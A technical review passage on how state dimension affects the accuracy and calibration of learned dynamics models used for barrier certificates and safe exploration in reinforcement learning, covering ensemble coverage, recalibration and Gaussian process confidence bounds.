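Tsiamis and Pappas (2021), in *Linear Systems can be Hard to Learn*, proved that the amount of data needed to learn a linear system grows polynomially with its state dimension if inputs or noise drive every state variable directly. They also proved that it grows at least exponentially, whatever the learning method, for some systems in which most variables respond only through weak links to others. They simulated a chain in which the input drives only the last variable and every other variable moves halfway towards its neighbour's value at each step. The number of samples needed appeared to grow exponentially with the length of the chain.

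Their upper bound depends on the *controllability index*, roughly the number of steps the inputs need to influence every variable. Cart-pole, which has one motor, has an index of 4 in a linear approximation. A system with the Walker's 17 variables and six motors could have an index as low as 3, so by this measure a larger robot is not necessarily harder to learn.

Tsiamis and Pappas measured the error in the estimated coefficients, which differs from prediction error on the training distribution. If a variable hardly moves in the training data, a wrong coefficient for it hardly affects predictions on that data, but it matters when a new policy moves the variable. *Learning to Control Linear Systems can be Hard* (2022) proves that learning to stabilise some systems with fewer inputs than states can also take exponentially more data as the dimension grows.

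*Limits of Learning Linear Dynamics from Experiments* (2026) separates the two kinds of error by varying the state dimension n while the experiment can reveal only five dimensions of the system. The relative error stayed near zero for the revealed part at each n. For the whole system it followed (n − 5)/n, which is 0.5 at n = 10. In this case, the error grew with n only because the experiment gave no information about the added dimensions.

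### Experiments that vary the dimension

Lambert and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of dimension on neural dynamics models. They simulated linear systems of the form s′ = As + Ba + noise, initially with three state variables and one action. They set every diagonal entry of A to the same number ρ and every entry below the diagonal to zero. This makes ρ the only eigenvalue of A, so disturbances eventually die out if ρ is between −1 and 1. They drew the remaining entries of A, and those of B, at random between −1 and 1. They trained networks with two hidden layers of 256 units on 100 trajectories and tested them on another 100.

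The system's stability had the largest effect on prediction error. When ρ was well below 1, the error of a long prediction settled at a steady level. The error grew quickly as ρ approached 1, and above 1 it became too large to plot.

They then fixed ρ at 0.5 and increased the state dimension from 3 to 9, 27 and 81. Errors compounded much faster in the larger systems. But each variable's next value is a weighted sum of the current values, so adding variables also strengthened the dynamics. On average, the absolute weights in the top row of A add up to 1.5 with three variables and 40.5 with 81. Lambert and colleagues repeated the experiment with this sum capped at 3 in every row. The baseline error still rose with dimension, but errors no longer compounded faster. They concluded that extra dimensions add little to compounding error if the underlying dynamics stay similar.

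The higher baseline is the more relevant result for a barrier certificate, which uses only one-step predictions, and it is consistent with Luo and Ma's observation. It is hard to interpret, though, because Lambert and colleagues' error formula sums the squared errors of all the state variables, while their discussion refers to an average. If they used the sum, going from 3 to 81 variables would multiply the error by 27 even if the average squared error per variable stayed the same.

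The experiment also provides little evidence about how much data each dimension requires, because every trajectory had its own A and B, so there was no single function for the network to learn. In the three-variable systems, setting B to zero reduced the error about 100-fold, and training on more than ten trajectories brought little improvement. A linear model, and even one that always predicted zero, did about as well as the networks.

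*Inner Product Regularization for Imitation Learning* (2026) isolates the effect of the number of inputs more cleanly, although it trains policies to copy demonstrations instead of learning dynamics. The experiment added state variables that were irrelevant to the task and kept the number of demonstrations fixed. In one task with 100 demonstrations, a plain network's final error rose from 0.5 with 8 state variables to 7.4 with 32. The paper's regularised training limited the rise to between 0.2 and 0.9. Irrelevant variables can therefore increase error by themselves, but regularisation prevented much of the increase. The number of demonstrations was deliberately set too low for the plain network to solve the 16-variable version, so these results apply when data are scarce.

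None of these experiments trains a model of a nonlinear system while changing only the number of state variables. A direct test of Luo and Ma's remark would have to do that and measure both accuracy and calibration on the training distribution.

### Why benchmarks do not settle the question

Comparing standard benchmark tasks is a poor substitute, because their systems differ in much more than dimension. Walking robots make and break contact with the ground. Whether a foot hits the ground during the next time step can depend on a tiny difference in its height, and an impact changes its velocity almost instantly. The next state is therefore nearly a discontinuous function of the current one, which violates the smoothness that the classical rate assumes. A robot with four feet also has 16 possible combinations of feet touching the ground. Stiff parts cause a related problem, since a small error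 in position can produce a large error in force.

Lambert and colleagues' data from a real four-legged robot combine several of these difficulties. The robot had 52 state variables and 60 action variables, its controller switched commands whenever a foot touched or left the ground, and the dataset contained only 3,800 points. They present the robot as an example of how high dimension can reduce accuracy, but the foot contacts or the shortage of data could equally be responsible.

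Error caused by prediction targets with unequal scales can also be mistaken for an effect of dimension. *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* (2025) examined Janner and colleagues' MBPO algorithm on the DeepMind Control suite of simulated tasks. MBPO's model predicts the change in state and the reward together. Its reward predictions clustered near zero even when the true rewards were much larger, and putting the targets on a common scale nearly eliminated this error. A model with more outputs has more chances for such a mismatch. If the poorly predicted output is a variable with a safety limit, such as the pole's angle, the certificate becomes less reliable even when the total error is small.

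*Stealing That Free Lunch* (2024) found that MBPO, with the same settings that worked in the OpenAI Gym benchmark, failed to improve its policy on six DeepMind Control tasks. Several of those tasks have close counterparts in Gym, so state dimension is unlikely to explain the difference.

The amount of training data also matters. *Scaling Law of Neural Koopman Operators* (2026) studies models that map the state to a longer vector whose dynamics are approximately linear. Lengthening this vector reduced prediction error when there was enough data, but could increase it when there was little. The vector's length is a design choice, not the state dimension, but the result shows how a fixed amount of data can change the apparent effect of extra dimensions. A fixed network size has a similar effect if larger systems also have more complex dynamics, since the network may then be too small to model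 them.

The choice of error measure can hide a model's failures. *Not All Errors Matter* (2026) tested planners with 48 kinds of deliberately inaccurate model in a task that involved fetching a key. Models whose total errors agreed to within 1% differed by 60 percentage points in how often the planner succeeded. One learned model had small errors on every state variable but never predicted that the agent would pick up the key, and the planner using it never reached the goal. Averaging error over more variables makes it easier to miss a model's failure to predict a rare event like this.

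Any of these factors might have contributed to what Luo and Ma saw.

### From one step to many

A predictive safety filter plans with a *rollout*, a simulated trajectory in which each prediction becomes the input to the next. An early error therefore affects every later prediction.

Let ε be the largest one-step error at any state in the rollout, and let e_k be the distance between the predicted and true states after k steps. Suppose that the true dynamics have *Lipschitz constant* L, meaning that one step can multiply the distance between two states by at most L. The model's new error adds at most ε, and the dynamics multiply the existing error by at most L, so

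e_{k+1} ≤ ε + L e_k.

The rollout starts from the true state, so e₀ = 0. Applying the inequality H times gives

e_H ≤ ε(1 + L + … + L^(H−1)) = ε(L^H − 1)/(L − 1),

where the last form requires L ≠ 1. *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) proves this bound for deterministic dynamics. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the same growth rate and credits it to work by Asadi and colleagues in 2018. Small differences in L have large effects on long rollouts:

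| Lipschitz constant L | Bound after 10 steps | Bound after 50 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 6.5ε | 9.9ε |
| 1.0 | 10ε | 50ε |
| 1.1 | 16ε | 1,164ε |

If L is 1.1 and all the error is in the pole's angle, a one-step error of 0.001 radians could grow to 0.016 radians in ten steps. After 50 steps it could exceed 1.1 radians, more than five times the lean allowed in Move.

The state dimension does not appear in the formula, so it can affect the bound only through ε and L. In Lambert and colleagues' first set of larger systems, adding variables also raised L. The bound can be very pessimistic. Their cap on the rows of A still allows L = 3, which gives a bound of about 29,500ε after ten steps, yet errors in their stable systems levelled off. This is because L describes the worst possible single step, while the eigenvalue ρ determines whether disturbances die out in the long run.

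Dimension may still affect how quickly errors grow at first. *Understanding the superiority of multi-model ensemble forecasts through reservoir computing* (2026) measured forecast errors in Lorenz-96. Early errors grew much faster than the system's largest Lyapunov exponent, the long-run average rate at which nearby trajectories separate. The paper attributes the difference to the system's high dimension. That is plausible because errors have more directions in which to grow, but confirming it would require comparing systems of different sizes.

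The bound also requires ε to hold at the states the model predicts, which may lie outside the training distribution. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) compared models with and without layer normalisation, which rescales the activations inside a network. Errors exploded in 16 of 18 setups without it and in none with it. Models without it tended to fail sooner when trained on narrower data. The systems and their dimensions were the same in both cases, so network design and data coverage alone can determine whether a long rollout is usable.

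*SkyJEPA* (2026), which models quadrotor flight, measures how prediction errors compound with a *compounding ratio*. This is the model's error in a rollout divided by its error when it receives the true state at every step. A ratio above 1 means that feeding predictions back into the model has made them worse. Measuring both the one-step error and this ratio on systems of increasing dimension would show whether extra variables make one-step predictions worse or make errors grow faster.

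## Calibration as the state dimension grows

A certificate can still be valid when the model is inaccurate, if the model's confidence region is wide enough to contain the errors. Luo and Ma were therefore describing two problems when they wrote that their models became harder to make accurate and calibrated in higher dimensions. Calibration can get worse even if the error in each state variable stays the same, because a confidence region must contain the true values of all the variables at once.

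### Kinds of coverage

Suppose a model of the cart and pole gives a 95% interval for each of the four state variables. *Marginal coverage* is how often one variable, such as the pole's angle, falls inside its own interval. *Joint coverage* is how often all four variables fall inside their intervals at the same step. A barrier certificate needs joint coverage, because if even one variable falls outside its interval, the true next state is outside the predicted region.

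*Conditional coverage* is coverage at a particular state and action, rather than averaged over a dataset. For example, a region might always contain the truth near the middle of the track, where 90% of the data lie, but only 90% of the time near the edge. Its average coverage is 99%, but a policy that heads for the edge gets only 90% coverage there. Luo and Ma's strict sense of "calibrated" amounts to 100% joint coverage at every state and action.

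Conditional coverage is hard to measure because a test set rarely contains the same state twice. *A Unified Comparative Study with Generalized Conformity Scores for Multi-Output Conformal Regression* (2025) uses three substitutes. One searches for the slab of input space with the worst coverage, and the other two divide the test data into groups and measure coverage in each. (The paper uses "marginal coverage" in another sense, for the average over all inputs.)

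Coverage does not measure *sharpness*, which is how narrow the predictions are. A region that spans the whole state space always contains the true state, but no certificate could use it. Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues (2019), in *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the standard scores for probabilistic forecasts split into a calibration term and a sharpness term, so two models with the same score can differ in both. They argue that calibration matters much more than sharpness for planning. The argument is stronger for certificates, because only overconfidence endangers safety.

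A model can also *rank* its errors well, meaning that its predicted uncertainty is higher where its error is larger. A model that understates every error tenfold can still rank them perfectly. Ranking is enough for deciding where to collect more data, but the barrier condition requires the actual size of the error.

### From one variable to forty-five

If the errors in different variables are independent, the coverages of their intervals multiply. With perfectly calibrated 95% intervals, the joint coverage in d dimensions is 0.95^d, which is 81% for the cart and pole, 42% for the 17 observed quantities of the Walker, and 10% for a robot with 45 state variables.

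Widening the region fixes this problem. The wider region can be a box with longer intervals or a ball, which limits the total squared error. The table gives the sizes needed for 95% joint coverage when the errors are independent and Gaussian, in units of each variable's standard deviation. The last two columns show the effect on those regions if the true errors are 20% larger than the model predicts.

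| State dimension | Joint coverage of 95% intervals | Half-width of box | Radius of ball | Box coverage, errors 20% larger | Ball coverage, errors 20% larger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 95% | 1.96 | 1.96 | 90% | 90% |
| 4 | 81% | 2.49 | 3.08 | 86% | 84% |
| 17 | 42% | 2.97 | 5.25 | 79% | 68% |
| 45 | 10% | 3.25 | 7.85 | 74% | 43% |

The box seems to need little extra margin as the dimension grows. Going from one dimension to 45 widens each interval from 1.96 to about 3.3 standard deviations, whereas the ball's radius grows roughly as the square root of the dimension. Suppose one of the 45 variables is a pole's angle, with the 0.2-radian limit from Move and a standard error of 0.01 radians. Certifying a step with the box requires the predicted angle to stay about 0.03 radians inside the limit, compared with nearly 0.08 radians for the ball.

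The ball is better than the box for a safety limit that depends equally on all the variables. The corners of the 45-dimensional box are about 22 standard deviations from its centre, while the ball extends 7.85 in every direction. A neural barrier function can depend on any combination of variables, so neither shape is always better.

The last two columns show that understating the errors by 20% lowers coverage by five percentage points in one dimension. In 45 dimensions, it lowers coverage by 21 points with the box and 52 with the ball. A model with more state variables therefore needs more accurate uncertainty estimates to achieve the same joint coverage.

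These figures assume that errors in different variables are independent. If the errors are Gaussian, correlation can only raise the joint coverage of a box, up to 95% for the original intervals when a single underlying error moves all the variables together. Half-widths of 3.26 standard deviations are enough for 95% coverage in 45 dimensions under any correlation, because the 45 miss probabilities add up to no more than 5%.

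### Five predictions and the space between them

CRABS uses its networks' five mean predictions instead of intervals. More generously, one could take the confidence region to be the *convex hull* of these five points, the smallest convex shape that contains them.

Wendel's theorem of 1963, which Hayakawa, Lyons and Oberhauser (2021), in *Estimating the probability that a given vector is in the convex hull*, restate and extend, gives the probability that such a hull contains the truth. With n members and d dimensions, it is

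p = 1 − (1/2ⁿ⁻¹) [ C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, d−1) ],

where C(n−1, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n − 1.

In one dimension, the hull is the interval from the lowest prediction to the highest, and it misses the true value only if all five predictions are too high or all five are too low. These are 2 of the 32 possible patterns of error signs, so if all patterns are equally likely, the hull contains the true value with probability 15/16, or about 94%.

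In more than one dimension, the hull misses the true value when all five predictions lie on one side of some flat surface through the true value. More dimensions allow more ways to place such a surface. Reversing any combination of the five errors gives 32 patterns, and the hull misses the true value in 10 of them in two dimensions, 22 in three and 30 in four. The probability that the hull contains the true value is therefore 69% in two dimensions, 31% in three, 6% in four and zero in five or more.

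The theorem assumes that the members' errors are independent, that each error is as likely as its opposite, and that no d of the error vectors are linearly dependent. *Absorption Probabilities for Random Convex Hulls* (2026) gives a newer version that relaxes these assumptions somewhat, allowing members to differ in accuracy as long as reversing any one member's error leaves the joint distribution unchanged.

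Real ensembles break these assumptions, mostly in the unfavourable direction. Hayakawa and colleagues show that Wendel's figure becomes an upper bound if the errors are independent draws from one continuous distribution that is not symmetric. The bound also holds if each network's error combines a shared part and an independent part, because the errors are still independent draws from one distribution once the shared part is fixed. The exception is when all the errors lie in a space with fewer dimensions than the state. For example, if they all lay in a plane through the truth, the two-dimensional figure would apply.

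Adding ensemble members improves coverage, but the number needed grows with the state dimension d. According to Hayakawa and colleagues, an ensemble needs 2d members for a 50% chance of containing the truth. That is 8 members for the four-dimensional cart and pole and 90 for a 45-dimensional robot. By Wendel's formula, 95% coverage takes 14 members in four dimensions and a little over 100 in 45.

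A region that takes less computation is the box that runs from the lowest to the highest prediction in each variable. With five ensemble members, the box contains the true value of each variable 94% of the time, under the same symmetry assumption. If errors are also independent across variables, its joint coverage is 77% in four dimensions and about 5% in 45.

CRABS checks only the five points, which would cover their whole hull only if the certified set were convex in that area, and a neural barrier function does not ensure this. Under Wendel's assumptions, even the full hull would have contained the true next state only about 6% of the time in Move and Swing. Containment therefore cannot explain why CRABS had no violations there, and the remaining explanation is that its predictions were accurate. If the errors were larger in a bigger system, checking the five points would offer little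 protection.

### Why ensembles are overconfident on familiar data

Geometry explains why calibration is harder to achieve in many dimensions, but it does not explain why neural networks are miscalibrated in the first place, even on data like those they were trained on. One reason is the way they learn their variances. Each network in CRABS predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every state variable, and training minimises the negative log-likelihood. For one variable with observed value y, this is, up to a constant,

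(y − μ)² / (2σ²) + ½ log σ².

For a fixed error, the loss is lowest when σ² equals the squared error, so the network learns a variance that matches its errors on the training data. If it has partly memorised those data, its errors on new transitions from the same distribution will be larger than σ indicates. An error 20% larger than expected is not unusual for a neural network, and the table shows how much this can reduce joint coverage.

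The loss can also make the mean less accurate. Its gradient with respect to μ is (μ − y)/σ², so a large predicted variance weakens the correction to the mean. Inputs that are hard to fit early in training can therefore stay badly fitted.

The Gaussians in CRABS have diagonal covariances, so each network treats the errors in different variables as independent. In a mechanical system, these errors are often correlated. A misjudged contact force, for example, affects several joint speeds at once. Correlation affects the shape and size of the region. Suppose a designer assumes independence and sizes a ball for 95% coverage in 45 dimensions, but a single underlying error moves all 45 variables by the same number of standard deviations. The ball's coverage then falls to 76%, even though each variable's variance is correct.

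CRABS relies on disagreement among the means instead, which cannot reveal errors that all the networks share. Its five networks probably share many errors because they train on the same data, whereas Chua and colleagues resample the data for each network. The CRABS networks differ only in their random starting weights and the order of their training examples. In some ensembles, the networks also share most of their layers, called a *trunk*, and have only small separate output heads. The heads can then disagree only about information that the trunk carries.

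Limited capacity also produces shared errors. Abbas and colleagues compared several ways of estimating uncertainty when fitting their wavy curve with networks that were too small. The members of an ensemble agreed closely on the wrong curve inside the training range, and two other methods designed to detect a shortage of data also missed the error. A variance learned by maximizing likelihood did reveal it, because a network that cannot follow the curve can still learn to predict a large variance where its errors are large. With sufficiently large networks, the ensemble disagreed outside the training data, as it should.

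The two kinds of estimate therefore complement each other. Using only disagreement probably did no harm for a cart and pole, since the networks in CRABS, each with four hidden layers of 400 units, were large enough for that task. For a walking robot the same networks might be too small, and their five means could then agree on a wrong prediction even with unlimited data. Luo and Ma's difficulty could arise this way on the training distribution, although they did not test for it.

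### An audit in 45 dimensions

*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) measured the calibration of a published ensemble, RWM-U, on a much larger system, a four-legged robot called ANYmal D. RWM-U is the follow-up to the Robotic World Model, a learned simulator of the robot by Li, Krause and Hutter. It adds an ensemble of five predictors and lowers the policy's reward wherever they disagree. Singh tested the released model and rebuilt it from the papers and code. Before training, the rebuilt version's gradients matched the original's exactly.

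The released data consist of ten 20-second episodes with 45 state variables, recorded 50 times a second. Singh divided them into 20 non-overlapping trajectories of 400 steps. The main measure was *one-sigma coverage*, the share of errors smaller than the standard deviation of the ensemble's predictions. A calibrated Gaussian has 68% coverage.

Over rollouts of 100 steps (two seconds), the ensemble's disagreement ranked its actual errors well. The rank correlation between the two was 0.90, where 1 would mean identical order. Disagreement also ranked the errors better than the number of steps predicted ahead did.

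But its one-sigma coverage over those 100 steps was 4.6%. Reaching 68% would have required multiplying the stated uncertainty by 31. For a single step, which is all a barrier certificate uses, coverage was 16% and the multiplier was 6.6.

These figures are marginal, pooled over steps and variables, and joint coverage would be lower still. Even if each of the 45 variables had its nominal 68% coverage, all 45 errors would fall within one standard deviation only about three times in 100 million, assuming the errors are independent.

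Singh traced the shortfall to several causes:

- **Too little disagreement at one step.** The released model's mean squared error was 174 times what its disagreement implied. Rebuilt ensembles did better, with a ratio of 7.6 for members that shared a trunk and 2.6 for members trained separately, but these two figures come from only four test trajectories.
- **A shared trunk.** Each member had 89% of its parameters in common with the others. On all ten episodes, training the members separately reduced the ratio of error to disagreement at 100 steps by a factor of 1.8 and raised coverage by six points. The separate members also had 3.5 times as many parameters in total, so sharing may not account for the whole difference.
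- **Feeding back the average.** At each step of a rollout, the released code gives every member the ensemble's mean prediction as its next input. The members thus never drift apart, and their disagreement does not reflect the accumulated error. Letting each member continue from its own predictions raised coverage at 100 steps from 4.6% to 33%.

Singh also found a fault in the variances that the individual members predict. The code draws a sample from the predicted Gaussian and penalises its squared distance from the truth. The expected penalty is (μ − y)² + σ², which is smallest when σ is zero, whatever the error in μ. On synthetic data with known noise, a network trained this way predicted a standard deviation 22 times too small, while training with the likelihood loss recovered the correct noise level. The fault did not cause the 4.6% figure, because the reward penalty uses only the disagreement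 between members, but it would make a confidence region built from those variances too small.

Multiplying the disagreement by a single constant could not calibrate the model, because the factor needed rose from 6.6 at one step to 42 at 368 steps. Singh fitted a separate factor for each prediction length on nine episodes and tested it on the tenth. The separate factors brought one-sigma coverage to within ten percentage points of 68% at every length. Two-sigma coverage at 100 steps still reached only 84% instead of 95%, because large errors were more common than under a Gaussian. A certificate depends on those large errors, since a region with high joint coverage in 45 dimensions has to extend beyond three standard deviations.

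On episodes that the rebuilt models had not seen during training, coverage pooled over all the tests was 67%, almost exactly right, but only 72 of the 180 individual tests met the criterion. Errors in opposite directions cancelled out in the pooled figure, so average coverage was accurate even though conditional coverage often was not.

Singh found that, at one step, the rebuilt models had about the same ratio of error to disagreement on their own training episodes as on held-out ones. These 45-dimensional models were overconfident even on their training data, which supports the part of Luo and Ma's remark that concerns the training distribution.

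Singh's results do not show that the 45 dimensions caused the ensemble's overconfidence. Singh ran no smaller system for comparison, and a shared trunk or an averaged input could make an ensemble overconfident even in four dimensions. The evidence also comes from one robot with one gait. The released model's training data are unknown, and the rebuilt models had only 0.13% of the original's data budget. Singh did not train a policy, so the effect on behaviour is unknown.

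An uncertainty estimate that ranks prediction errors well can still rank dangers poorly. In *Learning from World Feedback*, Wang (2026) simulated a robot with a six-dimensional state that had to cross an arena with 12 obstacles, some of them moving. Without any penalty for uncertainty, 26% of runs ended in a collision. Penalising routes on which an ensemble's predictions diverged raised this to 34%, because the penalty steered the robot towards predictable places, including narrow corridors close to obstacles. Penalising routes that passed close to obstacles, judged by predicted distance readings, reduced collisions to 1% of runs.

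Wang limits this conclusion to settings where the robot cannot observe everything and the cost of failure is abrupt. A barrier certificate is also less prone to this mistake, because the function h determines what is dangerous and the model's uncertainty only determines how many next states to check. The result still suggests testing an uncertainty estimate against real failures. *Towards Safe World Models* similarly recommends comparing a model's uncertainty just before violations with its uncertainty in harmless but unfamiliar states.

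### Recalibration

*Recalibration* corrects a trained model's predicted probabilities using data held out from training. Malik and colleagues brought it to model-based reinforcement learning in 2019. For each held-out transition, they find where the observed value falls in the predicted distribution. If only 80% of observations fall below the model's 90th percentile, the correction relabels that point as the 80th percentile. A small function learned from many such comparisons corrects every percentile without changing the original network.

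They added recalibration to Chua and colleagues' ensemble, fitting a separate correction for each state variable after every trial. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the recalibrated version needed half as many samples as the original to reach a similar reward. It did at least as well as the original on two other control tasks. In a simpler decision problem, recalibration made no difference on synthetic data that matched the model's form, but it improved rewards on four real datasets that did not. Recalibration can therefore partly compensate for a model that is too simple.

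These experiments measured reward. Malik and colleagues also proved that, in a system with finitely many states, a calibrated model gives the correct average value for a policy. That helps with planning but not with a certificate, which cannot rely on averages. They acknowledged that their method is limited in high dimensions, because it relies on predictions that treat the state variables as independent, and recalibrating a full joint distribution exactly would take too much computation.

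*HopCast* (Shahid and Fleming, 2025) instead learns the prediction errors directly. One network predicts the next state without estimating uncertainty. For each output, a second model compares the starting state, current predicted state and time step with those stored in memory. It then draws 1,000 past errors, favouring those from similar situations. Their average corrects the prediction, and their spread gives an interval. Since the memory holds errors from complete rollouts, the intervals need not widen steadily as the rollout gets longer.

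Shahid and Fleming tested HopCast on five systems with two to seven variables, each at three noise levels. They measured calibration error as the sum of the squared differences between stated and actual coverage for nine intervals, from 10% to 90%. HopCast averaged 0.046, which corresponds to a typical gap of about 7 percentage points. The best ensemble method, which samples each next state from the networks' predicted distributions, averaged 0.075, or about 9 points.

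HopCast's calibration did not get worse with more variables. Its largest calibration errors, between 0.09 and 0.32, were on a two-variable model of a nerve cell, where the ensemble was better calibrated. Its errors on a five-variable weather model were below 0.01. The systems differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of dimension, and calibration was measured separately for each variable, so a fall in joint coverage would not show up.

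When Shahid and Fleming used HopCast for planning, its rewards were close to those of the best ensemble on all four control tasks, for example 7,170 against 7,100 on HalfCheetah. However, HopCast cannot give calibrated intervals for rollouts longer than those in its training data. It also needs a separate error model for each output, with a setting that Shahid and Fleming tuned by hand, so a 45-dimensional robot would need 45 error models.

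Recalibrating each variable separately does not determine the joint coverage. If four intervals each have exactly 95% coverage, their joint coverage can be anywhere from 80% to 95%, depending on how often the misses coincide. With 45 intervals, the range is 0% to 95%. *Multivariate Latent Recalibration for Conditional Normalizing Flows* (2025) notes that checking each dimension separately can miss dependencies between them.

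When a forecast of one variable is correct, the observed values are spread evenly over its percentiles, but this check does not extend directly to several variables. For two variables, the natural equivalent of the percentile is the predicted probability that both fall below their observed values. Even with a perfect forecast, this probability is not spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the variables are independent, it averages 1/4 rather than the 1/2 that an even spread would give.

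Newer methods therefore reduce each prediction and outcome to a single number and calibrate that number. The functions that perform this reduction are called *pre-ranks*, and *Enforcing Calibration in Multi-Output Probabilistic Regression with Pre-rank Regularization* (2025) uses them during training. An alternative is to recalibrate *highest-density regions*, which contain the outcomes with the highest predicted probability density. *Calibrated Multivariate Distributional Regression with Pre-Rank Regularization* (2026) describes this as a way to obtain joint calibration after training. For a Gaussian with independent errors of equal variance, the highest-density region is a ball, so recalibrating it at a single probability level means adjusting its radius.

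Reducing the outcome to a single number makes calibration a one-dimensional problem, but a model calibrated for that number can still be miscalibrated for others. For a certificate, the model must be calibrated for h at the next state, so some methods put a conformal margin on the safety condition itself.

Joint recalibration still gives only average coverage, and only for data like those used to fit it. Conformal prediction sets the width of a region from the errors on held-back data. It assumes that the held-back and future data are *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information. A new policy breaks this assumption, and CRABS changes its policy every round. Keeping misses rare also takes a lot of data. Singh treats whole episodes as the independent units, because errors within an episode are related. On that basis, a conformal region with 99.9% coverage would take at least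 999 held-back episodes.

Theoretical work usually needs much more than average coverage. *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (2026) assumes that, with high probability, the error in every state variable stays within a stated multiple of its predicted standard deviation, for all states and actions and in every learning round. The paper calls this assumption very common and suggests recalibration for neural networks, but recalibration on recorded transitions cannot establish it. The paper can justify the assumption when the dynamics belong to a known class of sufficiently smooth functions, for which proven error bounds exist.

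## Gaussian process models and provable confidence regions

A Gaussian process model can be proved calibrated if the designer can specify in advance a class of smooth functions that contains the dynamics. The proof also determines the size of the confidence region, which grows with the number of state and action variables.

### The bound and its assumptions

A Gaussian process predicts a single number, so the designer fits one to each state variable. Let f(z) be the next value of that variable after input z, the current state and action together. From n noisy measurements, the process predicts f(z) with mean μ(z) and standard deviation σ(z). Let κ be the kernel, K the matrix of its values among the recorded inputs, and λ the size of the measurement noise. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, and Koller, Berkenkamp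 and colleagues (2018), in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration*, base their safety proofs on the same bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every z satisfies

|f(z) − μ(z)| ≤ β σ(z), where β = B + 4λ √(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)).

The term B comes from the assumption that f is a weighted sum of copies of the kernel centred at different inputs, f(z) = Σ αᵢ κ(zᵢ, z), with a *norm* of at most B. The norm is the square root of Σ αᵢ αⱼ κ(zᵢ, zⱼ) and measures the function's complexity. If κ(z, z) = 1, a single kernel-shaped bump of height 3 has norm 3. Without noise, σ(z) is the largest possible error at z for a function of norm 1, given the recorded inputs. For a function of norm B, the error is therefore at most Bσ(z).

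The second term accounts for noise, whose tails must be no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation λ. The *information gain* γ appears because the learner chooses each measurement after seeing the earlier ones, so noise in those can affect where it measures next. Vakili, Khezeli and Picheny (2020), in *On Information Gain and Regret Bounds in Gaussian Process Bandits*, call this dependence the main challenge in proving such bounds. If f is instead a random draw from the Gaussian process, β only needs to grow like √ln(n/δ).

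Applying the bound to all the state variables at once gives a box that contains the true next state. This is calibration in Luo and Ma's strict sense, except that the guarantee can fail with probability at most δ over the whole run. With δ = 0.01, there is at least a 99% chance that the box contains the true next state at every step, however many steps the system takes.

### How the bound widens with dimension

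The information gain is the most information that n noisy measurements can provide about f. For a Gaussian process, it is the largest value of ½ ln det(I + K/λ²) over all choices of n inputs. It stays small when each measurement also provides a lot of information about f at other inputs, which is harder to achieve as the input dimension d grows.

Vakili and colleagues proved upper bounds on γ that match known lower bounds up to logarithmic factors. Two especially common kernels are the *squared-exponential* and the *Matérn*. The squared-exponential kernel is exp(−r²/2ℓ²), where r is the distance between two inputs and the *lengthscale* ℓ sets how far apart inputs can be and still have similar function values. This kernel describes infinitely smooth functions. The Matérn kernel allows rougher functions, and its parameter ν sets their smoothness.

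The table compares the cart and pole, which has five inputs, with the Walker, which has 23, using the half a million transitions that Luo and Ma started with. It assumes λ = 0.1, ν = 5/2 and κ(z, z) ≤ 1. The linear row gives a complete bound, which follows from the general theorem of Vakili and colleagues. The other two rows give growth rates with their unspecified constants set to 1.

| Kernel | Limit on γ | 5 inputs | 23 inputs |
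| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | ½ d ln(1 + n/(λ²d)) | 40 | 168 |
| Matérn, ν = 5/2 | n^(d/(d+5)) (ln n)^(5/(d+5)) | 2,600 | 76,000 |
| Squared-exponential | (ln n)^(d+1) | 5 million | 7 × 10²⁶ |

With a linear kernel and δ = 0.01, β rises from B + 2.7 to B + 5.3, which is manageable. With the Matérn figures, it would rise from about B + 20 to about B + 110.

The squared-exponential figures are too large to be actual values of γ. Each measurement can add at most ½ ln(1 + 1/λ²) to γ, so half a million measurements can add at most 1.2 million, and both figures exceed this. The squared-exponential kernel describes smoother functions than the Matérn kernel, so it should need less data, but its rate becomes the lower of the two only with far more data than anyone could collect. Usable figures require the constants, which depend on the lengthscale and the size of the state space.

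The half-width βσ can shrink even as β grows, provided σ shrinks faster. At the inputs the learner visits, σ is typically about √(γ/n) and β grows like √γ, so βσ scales as γ/√n. For a Matérn kernel, this shrinks only if the input dimension d is less than 2ν. With ν = 5/2, the pendulum meets this condition with three inputs, but the cart and pole does not, because its five inputs make d equal to 2ν. For the Walker, the guaranteed half-width would grow with more data, roughly as n^0.32.

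These limits apply to the theorem's guarantee, and the model's actual errors may be much smaller. According to Vakili and colleagues, it was unknown in 2020 whether the underlying confidence bound could be tightened. Their result was already a large improvement on the limit in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (2009), where the exponent of n was d(d+1)/(2ν + d(d+1)). Under that earlier limit, only a function of one input would have passed the same test.

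### Certifying and enlarging a safe region

Berkenkamp and colleagues combined the bound with a Lyapunov function v, whose value must fall at every step as the system moves towards a target state. The learner starts with this function, a rough physics model and a policy that is stable near the target. The Gaussian process learns only the error of the physics model.

If L_v is the steepest slope of v, the true value of v after a step lies within L_v βσ of its predicted value. The set of states with v(x) ≤ c is safe if v falls everywhere in it even in the worst case. Since no computer can check every state, the algorithm checks a grid and demands a larger fall at each grid point:

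worst-case v(next state) < v(x) − Lτ.

Here τ is the largest distance from any state to its nearest grid point, and L limits how quickly the change in v can vary between points. (The number of grid points grows exponentially with the state dimension.)

In each iteration, the algorithm improves the policy, finds the largest c that passes the check, and takes a measurement at the most uncertain state-action pair from which the system will stay inside the safe set. The new data reduce σ, so more states pass the check and the safe set can grow.

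Berkenkamp and colleagues proved that an idealised version eventually certifies everything that a learner could certify if it knew the next value of v to within ε. The number of measurements n must be large enough that

n/(β²γ) ≥ a constant × the number of grid points to explore / ε².

Since β² grows like γ, the left side grows like n/γ². For a Matérn kernel, this ratio grows without bound only if d < 2ν, the same condition as before. With ν = 5/2, the theorem therefore guarantees full exploration for a pendulum but not for a cart-pole.

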